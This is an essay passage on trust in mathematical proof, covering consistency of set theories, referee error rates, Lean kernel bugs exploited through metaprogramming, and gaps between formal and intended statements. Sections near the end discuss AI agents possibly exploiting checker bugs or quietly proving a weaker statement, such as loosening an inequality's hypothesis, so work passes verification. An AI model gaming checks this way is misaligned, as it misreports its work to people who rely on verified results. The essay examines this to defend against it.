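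Most of the axioms fit the picture easily. For example, if a set appears at one stage, all its subsets have appeared by that stage, so the set of those subsets appears at the next. Replacement fits less well. The philosopher George Boolos argued in 1971 that it does not follow from the idea of stages, because the idea does not settle how far the stages go. One can also doubt whether "all the subsets" of an infinite set is a clear notion, since ZFC does not settle even how many subsets the natural numbers have.

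The picture also supports the inaccessible cardinals that Lean needs. Zermelo described the stages in 1930 and pointed out that a stage at an inaccessible cardinal is itself a model of set theory. If the stages go on without end, it would be odd for them to stop just before the first such stage. Still, accepting that such a stage exists means assuming more than ZFC.

### Fruitful consequences

*Believing the Axioms* (1988), by the philosopher Penelope Maddy, examines the reasons set theorists give for their axioms. Some reasons come from the idea of a set, like those in the previous section. Others come from an axiom's consequences. Here Maddy followed Gödel, who suggested in 1947 that an axiom could be so successful that mathematicians should accept it even without an intuitive justification. Large cardinal axioms are the main modern example. They settle questions about definable sets of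 real numbers that ZFC leaves open, and the answers fit together well.

Fruitfulness alone is poor evidence of consistency, because every statement can be proved in an inconsistent theory. A theory's consequences count as evidence when people can check them in some other way. Chow illustrates this with Stefan, an imaginary strict formalist who thinks mathematics is only the manipulation of meaningless symbols. If a program searches for positive whole numbers *a* and *b* with *a*² = 2*b*², most mathematicians know that it will never find any, because √2 is irrational. Stefan can only note that predictions like this always seem to come true, which Chow calls the "unreasonable soundness" of mathematics.

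A proof of a universal arithmetical statement lets us predict that no computation will find a counterexample. Computers have tested a great many such statements and have not found a proved one to be false. The consistency of the underlying theory would explain this, but the evidence for ZFC is indirect because most of the tested statements can be proved in much weaker theories.

### How theories line up by strength

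Here, one theory is stronger than another if it proves the other consistent. Contrived theories can be incomparable, meaning that assuming either one is consistent isn't enough to prove that the other is. But nearly all the theories that mathematicians have proposed for their own sake can be ranked in a single order of strength. It runs from weak arithmetic through Peano arithmetic and second-order arithmetic to ZFC, then through inaccessible and measurable cardinals to the strongest axioms just below Reinhardt's. Theories that began in unrelated work, such as axioms about infinite games, have proved to be exactly as strong as particular large cardinal axioms.

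Many set theorists take this as a sign that the theories describe something real, since arbitrary inventions would hardly fit together so neatly. It is also some evidence for consistency. If two theories with quite different motivations are proved to be consistent or inconsistent together, a contradiction in either would mean a contradiction in both, and the people working on each theory would have to have missed it.

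There are two difficulties. First, logicians may call a theory natural partly because it fits the line, and Joel David Hamkins has argued that some of the exceptions are not contrived. Second, the line does not show where the contradictions begin, because Reinhardt's axiom also looked like the natural next step.

### Nelson's claim about arithmetic

Edward Nelson, the Princeton mathematician mentioned earlier, doubted even primitive recursive arithmetic. A numeral such as SSS0, for 3, is a row of successor signs followed by 0. If a property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, one can show that it holds of any numeral by taking the steps one at a time. In *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic*, a manuscript published after his death, Nelson (2015) objects that induction also covers expressions for numbers whose numerals nobody could write out. One example is a tower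 of six 2s, each the exponent of the one below it, which takes only eleven symbols to write in his notation. The usual argument that the expression would eventually reduce to a numeral counts the steps using numbers of the same kind, which Nelson thought was circular.

In September 2011, after 25 years of work, Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. He had adapted a new proof of Gödel's second theorem by Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz, which resembles the puzzle of the surprise examination. In the puzzle, a pupil rules out the last possible day for the exam, then the day before, and so on until none are left. Kritchman and Raz rule out the possible answers to a numerical question in the same way, on the assumption that the theory proves its own consistency. Nelson believed he needed only a limited form of consistency, which he could prove. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk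 independently found an error in his treatment of proofs generated by one of the programs in the argument, and Nelson withdrew his claim at once.

He went back to work the next day and had a new version by 2013. In an afterword to the manuscript, Sam Buss and Tao write that the first step of ruling out answers works, but that the later steps seem to assume that the theory is consistent, which the theory itself cannot prove.

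Nelson planned to derive a contradiction and have a computer verify it, and he wrote a program to check the steps. He finished only six of at least ten planned sections. The plan was good because people could accept a checked derivation of 0 = 1 without trusting the theory it was derived in. His failure to find a contradiction is also better evidence for consistency than ordinary use of the theory, since he was an able mathematician who spent decades looking for one.

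### Voevodsky's lecture

Voevodsky raised a different doubt in his September 2010 lecture, *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?* He pointed out that some properties of natural numbers are uncomputable. If someone proved both that the numbers have such a property and that they lack it, there might be no way to check which proof was right. He also objected that Gentzen justified the countdown principle only by calling it self-evident. Chow answers that Gentzen argued for it, using an induction that is not unusual by normal standards.

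Logicians who watched the recording disagreed about what Voevodsky meant. Ostrum (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, quotes Curtis Franks's complaint that the lecture repeatedly treats Gödel's theorem as evidence that Peano arithmetic is probably inconsistent. That would be a mistake, because the theorem applies to every consistent theory of this kind. Pratt (2011), in a comment with the same title, quotes William Messing's more sympathetic view that Voevodsky was asking how mathematics could survive if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent.

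A commenter on *But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?* (2011), a post on the logic blog M-Phi, thought the aim was to preserve the value of proofs made in theories that later turn out to be inconsistent, by reinterpreting the type theory that proof assistants use. This aim makes sense even for people who are confident in arithmetic. Reverse mathematics does something similar for individual theorems.

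### New Foundations

Willard Van Orman Quine's set theory New Foundations, proposed in 1937, is a useful test of how far to trust a theory just because no one has found a contradiction in it. Quine started from a theory in which sets come in numbered levels, with each set's members one level below it. He then dropped the levels but kept the restriction they impose on definitions. A condition can define a set only if one can number its variables so that, wherever "*x* is a member of *y*" occurs, *y*'s number is one higher than *x*'s. The variables in "*x* is not a member of *x*" cannot be numbered this way, so Russell's class does not arise. But those in "*x* = *x*" can, so there is a set of everything. Frege's definition of number also works again, with 3 as the set of all three-membered sets.

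Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency*, describes how New Foundations lost its good reputation. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that the theory refutes the axiom of choice, which nobody had expected. In the same year Rosser, who had helped refute Church's logic, published a mathematics textbook based on New Foundations. Ronald Jensen proved in 1969 that the theory is consistent if it allows objects that have no members but are not the empty set. That removed most worries about the restriction on definitions, but Quine's own version remained in doubt.

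Randall Holmes showed in 1995 that New Foundations is consistent exactly when tangled type theory is. In tangled type theory, a set's members at any one lower level determine its members at all the other lower levels. Holmes found this so strange that the result left him undecided about whether New Foundations is consistent. From 2010 he claimed to have a proof that it is, but the early versions contained errors and he calls the argument "insanely complicated". Chow (2022) wrote in *The consistency of NF in Lean?* that the community had not yet digested the proof.

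Sky Wilshaw verified the difficult part of the consistency proof in Lean in 2024 by constructing a model of tangled type theory. Holmes and Wilshaw's paper *NF is Consistent* (2015) now includes refinements from the verification. The step from tangled type theory to New Foundations has still been proved only on paper, though Holmes describes it as a variant of Jensen's argument and plans to formalise it.

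Lean's theory assumes inaccessible cardinals, but Wilshaw (2024), in *New Foundations is consistent*, explains that the proof could be carried out in ZFC without them. Holmes thinks a much weaker theory would be enough, perhaps only a simple theory of types with an axiom of infinity. The construction currently uses the stages of the set hierarchy numbered by countable ordinals, all of which exist in ZFC.

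The result gives no support to ZFC, since it assumes that ZFC, or something close to it, is consistent. But it shows that 87 years without a contradiction were not misleading in this case, although the theory had no clear picture behind it and many people distrusted it. Reinhardt cardinals without choice may turn out to be inconsistent, which would count the other way. The two cases suggest that a long period without a contradiction is some evidence of consistency, and stronger evidence when a clear picture explains it.

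### Evidence from use

Much of the case for ZFC comes from people who have worked with it for a long time, tried to find a contradiction in it and taught it to others. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described this kind of process for theorems. Users of a proof checker therefore also rely on this process, even when nobody has read the proof they are checking.

Smith explains such confidence with an image from Quine, in which beliefs form a net rather than a pyramid and any of them, even an axiom, can be revised. On this view, mathematicians believe the axioms partly because of the theorems, as well as the other way round. For example, Peano arithmetic would look suspicious if it refuted something people could verify by counting.

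Machine checking has an advantage here, because mathematicians scrutinize a theory's consistency once and the result supports every theorem in it, whereas each journal proof needs its own readers. But most of that scrutiny has gone to set theory. It supports confidence in Lean only through arguments such as Carneiro's, which was a paper proof that people had to read.

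## How often errors get past referees and past proof checkers

Doubts about consistency apply to both journal proofs and machine-checked proofs, so the practical difference depends on how many errors referees and proof checkers miss. Nobody has measured either rate well. The evidence about journals comes from interviews, a few small counts and recent AI searches for errors. For checkers it is mostly bug reports, which are hard to turn into a rate.

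### What referees do

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. The editors talked mostly about highly ranked journals, where refereeing is probably most careful.

Editors usually ask one referee to check a paper, because the work is slow and a second report would duplicate it. A typical check takes eight to ten hours. Few referees read line by line. They look for the steps where a proof of that kind is likely to fail, study those, and skip what seems plausible. One said that for a well-known problem they would open a 70-page paper at page 37, because they knew the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then "simply believed the second part". Referees also check less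 when the author has a good record.

Referees who work like this rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they find a step they cannot follow, and the author then explains it, repairs it or occasionally withdraws the paper. The editors held the author responsible for correctness and said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". In an earlier survey of 13 editors by Christian Geist and colleagues, only half expected referees to check every detail.

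Most of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed thought that serious mistakes were rare. He sees some support for this in how such mistakes become stories, especially when they happen at a leading journal. This is weak evidence, because a mistake can become a story only after somebody finds it. According to the editors, mistakes usually come to light when someone, often the author, tries to use a result, so a mistake in a paper that nobody uses can remain there indefinitely. One interviewee found a fatal mistake in his own paper while reading the galley proofs for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, after the referee had missed it.

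### Counting errors in published papers

Joseph Grcar studied journal corrections in 2013 and concluded that mathematics has low correction rates but probably no fewer errors than other fields (quoted in gaddeswarup, 2013, *Errors in mathematics literature*). He suspected that an emphasis on perfection discourages mathematicians from discussing mistakes. The blogger gaddeswarup and a collaborator were still finding mistakes in a paper they had published ten years earlier.

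In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) used reviews of 84 papers that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman had read the papers with unusual care. Lamport counted a paper as wrong if it contained a serious false statement that the author had believed. By that standard, 28 of the 84 papers, a third, had an error, and in 11 of those a result itself was wrong. Two of the wrong results depended on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors.

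Lamport calls the data meagre. The papers are not a random sample, and all of them belong to Bergman's own field. Lamport counted the errors in the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and is reassured that he got the same total. But on the second count he could not decide how to classify one review and chose the option that made the totals match, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The study is still valuable because a specialist had read every paper in it.

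In most of the papers with errors, Bergman faulted the proof but did not report that the result was false. Hales likewise writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too abundant to catalogue. Relying on such a theorem does no harm, although its proof does not justify the confidence placed in it. So a third may be a fair guess at the share of published proofs that are wrong, but it is too high for the share of published theorems that are false.

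### Errors that lasted for years

Some false theorems have survived for decades. Hales's examples include Josip Plemelj's 1908 solution to Hilbert's twenty-first problem, on differential equations, which mathematicians accepted until Andrei Bolibruch refuted it in 1989. A false theorem about shapes in the plane, published in 1937, was generalised in 1944, and R. H. Bing found a counterexample only in 1948. De Millo and colleagues counted generalising a theorem among the ways mathematicians become confident in it, but generalising this one did not expose the mistake. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) collects further errors by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which went unnoticed for many years after publication.

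Voevodsky's interest in proof assistants came partly from his own mistakes. One was a theorem about describing spaces algebraically, which he published with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but Voevodsky believed it until 2013. The other was a key lemma in a paper from the early 1990s that supported much of his later work. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used its results, but Voevodsky discovered the error only when he lectured on the material in 1999 and 2000, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. He then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications.

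Mathematicians cared about that paper, studied it and built on it for years, so it met nearly all the conditions of the community view. This attention protected the applications, which turned out to be correct, but it did not expose the faulty lemma.

### The Kepler conjecture

Referees have the most trouble with proofs that depend on large calculations. The proof of the Kepler conjecture that Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished in 1998 combined a long written argument with computations that took about 2,000 hours on the workstations of the time. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but had no energy left to continue, and the journal published the paper even though they could not certify all the calculations.

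Hales responded by organising a formal proof, mostly in HOL Light, which his team completed in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 person-years of work and 500,000 lines of code. The formal proof answered the referees' doubts about the calculations, though people still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed Kepler's claim.

Formalisation is now much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had written in 11 days. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at it, and he writes on his Xena blog that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic, whose work he was checking, gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone may repeat a Lean check, but few people have the equipment to do so for a proof of this size.

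### What AI has found in recent papers

AI also lets researchers look for errors on a larger scale. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study for the MathArena project by Jasper Dekoninck, Tim Gehrunger and others. They had a language model extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. They verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

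| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording has a gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The method finds false theorems but not faulty proofs of true ones, so it should find far fewer errors than Lamport did. The papers had not necessarily been peer reviewed. Gehrunger thinks the rate fell in August because some authors had started running AI checks before posting. He adds that errors in arguments written by AI may be harder for a model to detect. The later rate of 1.5% represents only two papers, while the earlier rate would have produced about eight. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

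Errors also turn up in refereed papers. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and all five were real. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from one of the most selective journals. Seven were false as stated because the Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Readers would normally supply such an assumption without noticing, but a proof assistant requires it to be stated. The people writing the formal statements made mistakes more often, in 11 of the 50.

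The largest collection so far is Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, for which AI translated research papers into Lean. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, it covers about 28,000 papers, and 1,109 of the records (about 4%) are labelled as having a key claim disproved. This is not yet an error rate because, according to the project, a mismatch may mean that the AI mistranslated the claim, not that the paper is wrong. AI agents had reviewed the records, but nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors.

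At least one author has confirmed an error. Zeilberger (2026) wrote that the project had found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in one of his papers, along with an easy fix. The mistake was obvious to him in hindsight, and he thinks the referees missed it because they believed the lemma, which was true, and read the passage a little too quickly. One would expect this kind of mistake to survive if referees skip what seems plausible.

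### Three retractions among 722 papers

OpenAI's October 2026 release looks like a natural experiment, because only about 45% of its papers came with Lean code, and the three papers retracted by 12 November all lacked it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the papers on 6 October and withdrew those three in less than 24 hours.

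We can infer very little about Lean from this. If the code made no difference, the chance that all three retractions would fall among the 55% of papers without it is 0.55³, or about one in six. If the same sign error ran through all three papers, the retractions amount to a single event, with a chance of 55%. Papers with Lean code may also differ in other ways, such as covering subjects that are easier to formalise. Some of the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

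Three retractions in 722 papers do not show that nearly all the papers were correct, because people withdraw a paper only after somebody notices an error, and most of these had been public for only a few weeks. Closer reading can find more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes running OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

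### The Lean bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps marked for later, and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested types, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. The kernel replaces the nested part, "list of trees", with an auxiliary type. If the nested part had an argument that none of its type's constructors used, that argument disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could therefore put an expression there that broke Lean's typing rules and use the resulting definition to prove `False`.

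Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the argument before passing the definition to the kernel. The false proof skipped this check by using metaprogramming, code that builds a definition and sends it straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura thought this misguided because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

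The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had a different bug. When an expression took one component out of a record, nanoda did not check the name of the record's type. The false disproof put such an expression in the skipped argument. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean.

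Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become good enough to detect them.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. They then worked with Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel. He found several, and the developers made six more fixes. These bugs, too, were reachable only through metaprogramming.

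### Other ways a false proof can get through

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) described a fault in Lean outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits, where Ilunga works, found it while using a language model to review code. Lean has a function for cutting a piece out of a string of text. If the requested position is extremely far beyond the end, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Evaluating the same expression both ways therefore "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

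The false proof needed a tactic called `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and adds its result as an axiom without the kernel repeating the calculation. `#print axioms` lists this extra axiom, so a careful reader would have noticed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the fault about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

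Other proof assistants have had bugs too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, which he created, and several in Rocq that involved recursive functions defined by pattern matching. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, mention a bug in Rocq's kernel in the early 2010s that briefly let it certify incorrect theorems. Paulson considers HOL Light and the related system HOL4 the safest choices, and Isabelle nearly as good. Even HOL Light has had known weaknesses. Hales explained in 2013 that its programming language let users alter text after creating it, so a malicious user could change what a theorem appeared to state after the kernel had proved it.

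Hardware can also fail, for example when a particle produced by cosmic rays changes a value in memory. Hales estimated that, at a typical error rate for memory chips, about 40 such changes would occur during a large calculation about the symmetry structure E₈, which ran for 77 hours with 64 gigabytes of memory. People have repeated that calculation about five times with identical results, so any changes must have been harmless or corrected. The risk grows with running time, and a long formal proof can take many hours to check.

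### Whether any of Mathlib was wrong

Bugs matter most if someone has relied on them by accident. De Moura reports no theorem in Mathlib that depended on the bugs of 2026. Mathlib's contributors write ordinary Lean code, and the bugs required definitions that only specially written code can produce, so an honest mistake was unlikely to trigger them.

Con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof, has accepted all of Mathlib, so none of its theorems was accepted only because of a bug in the official kernel. Hales puts their number at nearly 300,000. If bad proofs occurred at random, finding none among 300,000 would suggest a rate below about one in 100,000. The theorems are not a random sample, since they depend on one another and many were well known before anyone formalised them, but the gap between Mathlib and published papers is so large that this hardly matters. Even if Lamport's figure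 of one in three were a hundred times too high, journal proofs would still be wrong hundreds of times as often as Mathlib's.

These figures are about proofs that people wrote in good faith, so they are less informative about proofs that a person or an AI system might construct to get past a checker.

### The dispute over independent checkers

In his post of 30 July, Paulson used the Collatz episode to question the value of storing proofs. Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can check, but he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the kernel had missed. He compared storing these objects to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. Isabelle does not need to store them because only its small core can create theorems.

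Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda, the second checker, had caught all the further bugs that Selsam found in the official kernel. Paulson may well not have known about these bugs when he wrote.

But the two statements are about slightly different things. Selsam was looking for bugs and testing what would catch them. De Moura does not describe a false theorem that anyone believed until an independent checker exposed it, though the tests show that nanoda would probably have caught one. The Collatz disproof would not have passed an up-to-date copy of nanoda either, which is why de Moura advises people to keep both programs current.

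Paulson's larger complaint was that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory and in the simple type theory of Isabelle and HOL Light, developers derive recursive definitions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a contradiction. He was not sure why type theories like Lean's could not do the same. In August, Breitner partly showed that they can. He announced a tool that reconstructs every kind of inductive type Lean allows, including nested ones, from five basic types and proves that the reconstructions obey the right rules. A checker that uses it needs much less code for the part of the kernel that failed in July.

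This does not settle which design is better. A smaller kernel has fewer places for a bug, and a second kernel gives another chance to catch any that remain. Hales's view of HOL Light suggests that even a system with a very small kernel benefits from a second checker. He expected that translating the proof into HOL Zero, a separate checker by Mark Adams, would expose all the weaknesses he knew of.

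### When a second check multiplies the protection

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept a given false proof one time in a million. The general rule is:

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If one checker accepts one in 1,000 false proofs and half of those also fool a second checker, both accept one in 2,000, so adding the second only halves the risk. The benefit depends entirely on the fraction of the first checker's errors that the second also misses, which can be large for several reasons.

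Checkers can share code, as lean4lean did with the official kernel. The same parts can also be difficult to write in different checkers. Breitner thinks that the theory of nested types was always plausible but that the bookkeeping is awkward, so different programmers are likely to make mistakes there.

People can also be wrong to think they are working independently. Hales retells Richard Feynman's story of two teams of physicists who spent two years calculating a magnetic property of the electron and got the same value. Experiments disagreed, and both teams turned out to have made the same arithmetic error because their calculations were less separate than everyone had thought. AI reviewers may have the same weakness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a flawed proof that GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, which come from the same company,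 found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

The multiplication also assumes that false proofs arrive roughly at random. Somebody looking for a false proof that both checkers accept can try as many as they like and needs to succeed only once. They can succeed whenever both checkers have bugs that a single proof can exploit, as was the case for a short while in July. Fixing bugs quickly helps, and so does adding more checkers, because the attacker then needs a bug in each of them. A checker with a correctness proof helps most, since it should have no such bug in its checking code.

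### Whether AI systems cheat this way

AI systems write many of the longest Lean proofs and sometimes look for shortcuts, so some people worry that an agent might exploit a bug in Lean when it cannot find a proof. Breitner calls the concern theoretical and, as of 3 December 2026, had not seen an agent try this unasked. The only cases Breitner mentions are "publicity stunts" in which people had made it look as if an agent had done so.

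He works on Lean and followed the bugs of 2026 closely, so he is well placed to know. But his remark is about attempts that people noticed. A successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until somebody ran it through a checker without the bug. People now routinely do this for important results, and the Riemann proof passed several checkers, including con-leche. But perhaps nobody does it for the many less prominent AI proofs.

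An agent could also cheat more easily by proving a weaker statement that looks like the one it was asked to prove than by searching for a bug in the kernel. The proof would be valid, so every checker would correctly accept it.

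## Whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean

A kernel cannot detect that a formal statement is weaker than intended, because its input does not include the question people were trying to answer. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with that question, and an argument from the 1980s suggests that this comparison will always be necessary.

### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can only relate formal objects to one another. Whether a formal description fits a physical computer is a different kind of question, so no proof can settle it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, make the same argument about mathematics, with an informal question in place of the computer:

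1. Suppose we want a program to check that a formal statement *S* expresses an informal question *Q*.
2. A mechanical check needs two formal objects, so someone must first write *Q* as a formal statement *S′*.
3. A program can then check that *S* and *S′* are equivalent, but not that *S′* expresses *Q*.
4. Writing another formal version raises the same problem again, so the chain ends only when someone judges that a formal statement means what mathematicians mean.

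They conclude that no tool could ever do this job, but their argument rules out only a proof that the formal and English statements match. A language model can compare a Lean statement with an English one and give a verdict without first writing *S′*. Neither its verdict nor an expert's is a proof, so how far to trust a program's judgement depends on how often it is right. The regress also applies to journal papers, whose readers have to understand the terms as the author meant them.

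### How statements go wrong

Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives a two-line Lean statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is weaker than intended but still provable is more dangerous. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) illustrate this in *ProofVMM* with the inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2, which holds for all non-negative real numbers *a* and *b*. If an AI agent changes the condition to "at least 1", the statement still compiles and can be proved, but it no longer covers pairs with a number below 1.

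Another problem is that a Lean function must return a value for every input of its type. Mathlib's square root returns 0 for negative numbers, and dividing by 0 gives 0. So "some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" is a theorem in Lean, with *x* = 0 as the example, although no mathematician would accept it. A formal statement that does not exclude such inputs can be true only because of the values Lean assigns to them.

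The order of phrases matters too. "Everyone has a mother" does not mean that one person is the mother of everyone. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Scharf noticed such a difference in 2017 in Hales's version of the Kepler conjecture. Hales proved that in a ball of radius *r*, the density of a packing is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* may depend on the packing. The intended statement uses a single constant for all packings.

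The weaker version still gives the Kepler conjecture in its usual form. For any one packing, *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the overall density is at most π/√18, or about 74%. But the weaker version gives no useful limit for a ball of a fixed size, because *c* could be enormous for some packings. Although the formal proof was one of the most careful anyone had attempted, checking it would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

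Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper's title. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "with Lean code" to mean "main theorem checked" would be wrong about one time in eight.

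Lean code can prove less than the papers it accompanies claim. Six papers that OpenAI dated 4 December 2026 concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers claim infinitely many exceptions, while the Lean code proves only that there is one.

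The papers also give two routes to an exception. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the Lean proof follows only one of them. The other uses tools that Morrison helped to invent, and Morrison jokes that "maybe it is nonsense" until someone formalises it. So the conjecture is false, but nobody had yet checked in Lean the second route or the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

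Labels on shared projects can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten parts of a public campaign to formalise faster algorithms for multiplying whole numbers. The project's website marked five of them as proved, but only three of the proofs established the full claim. The other two covered only particular numerical cases.

### When the statement itself is long

Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can usually spot such differences quickly if the statement is short. The statement is short only if a library already defines the notions in it.

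The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement has to list all the groups, including the 26 sporadic ones that belong to no infinite family, and Mathlib does not yet define most of those. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, a library written by AI agents. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement, by far, is that Axiom's code proves it.

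A proof that every finite simple group is on the list is evidence that the sporadic groups are defined correctly. If one were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim would be false and nobody could prove it in a sound theory. But a proof would not expose a list that was too broad, for instance because one entry was defined so loosely that it covered groups it should not.

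Statements without proofs lack even this support. When Buzzard wrote in November 2026, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a reader would have to check in ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to about 20.6 megabytes and the statements to about 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. They estimate that the right reader could get through one of the longer statements, which is 223 lines, in an afternoon.

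But the statement files also introduce 218 new definitions to support 38 theorems. The file on the closest vector problem, a lattice problem that matters in cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the class NP. A reader therefore has to check these definitions as well as the theorems. According to OpenAI's records, only AI agents had reviewed the release.

Kallel and El Louadi sensibly recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. However, they do not report how many of the 218 notions Mathlib already defined, and Buzzard's examples suggest that Mathlib often has gaps.

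### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results was a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes from the early 1980s. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra, which often loses information about the group. Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group if the group has Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity, and every element *x* except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form *gxg*⁻¹). OpenAI announced infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share the same algebra.

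A critique appeared within a day. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon in September, calls the disproof "invalid" and says the conjecture remains open. Kallel and El Louadi report that its main objection was that OpenAI's groups fail the condition about conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The institution named in the critique seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi, writing four weeks after the release, considered the dispute unresolved and took no side.

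They could have gone further without any expertise in von Neumann algebras. By their own account, the Lean statement includes the condition about conjugates and defines it in the standard way. Lean accepted a proof that the groups satisfy this condition, so the groups do satisfy it unless the proof exploited a soundness bug. Kallel and El Louadi describe the dispute as being about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups OpenAI used. The kernel checks whether lemmas apply, but they treat this as a mismatch that nobody could find by reading the statement.

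The critique included its own Lean proofs. If the two sets of theorems contradicted each other, Lean could prove `False`. Far more likely, the critique's Lean code describes something other than OpenAI's groups.

The definitions are a better place to look for trouble, and Kallel and El Louadi found one that needs thought. Property (T) concerns all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are spaces of vectors with a notion of length and angle. The Lean definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. This makes no difference for a countable group, because if such a group lacks property (T), countably many vectors are enough to show it, and the part of the Hilbert space they generate is small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe.

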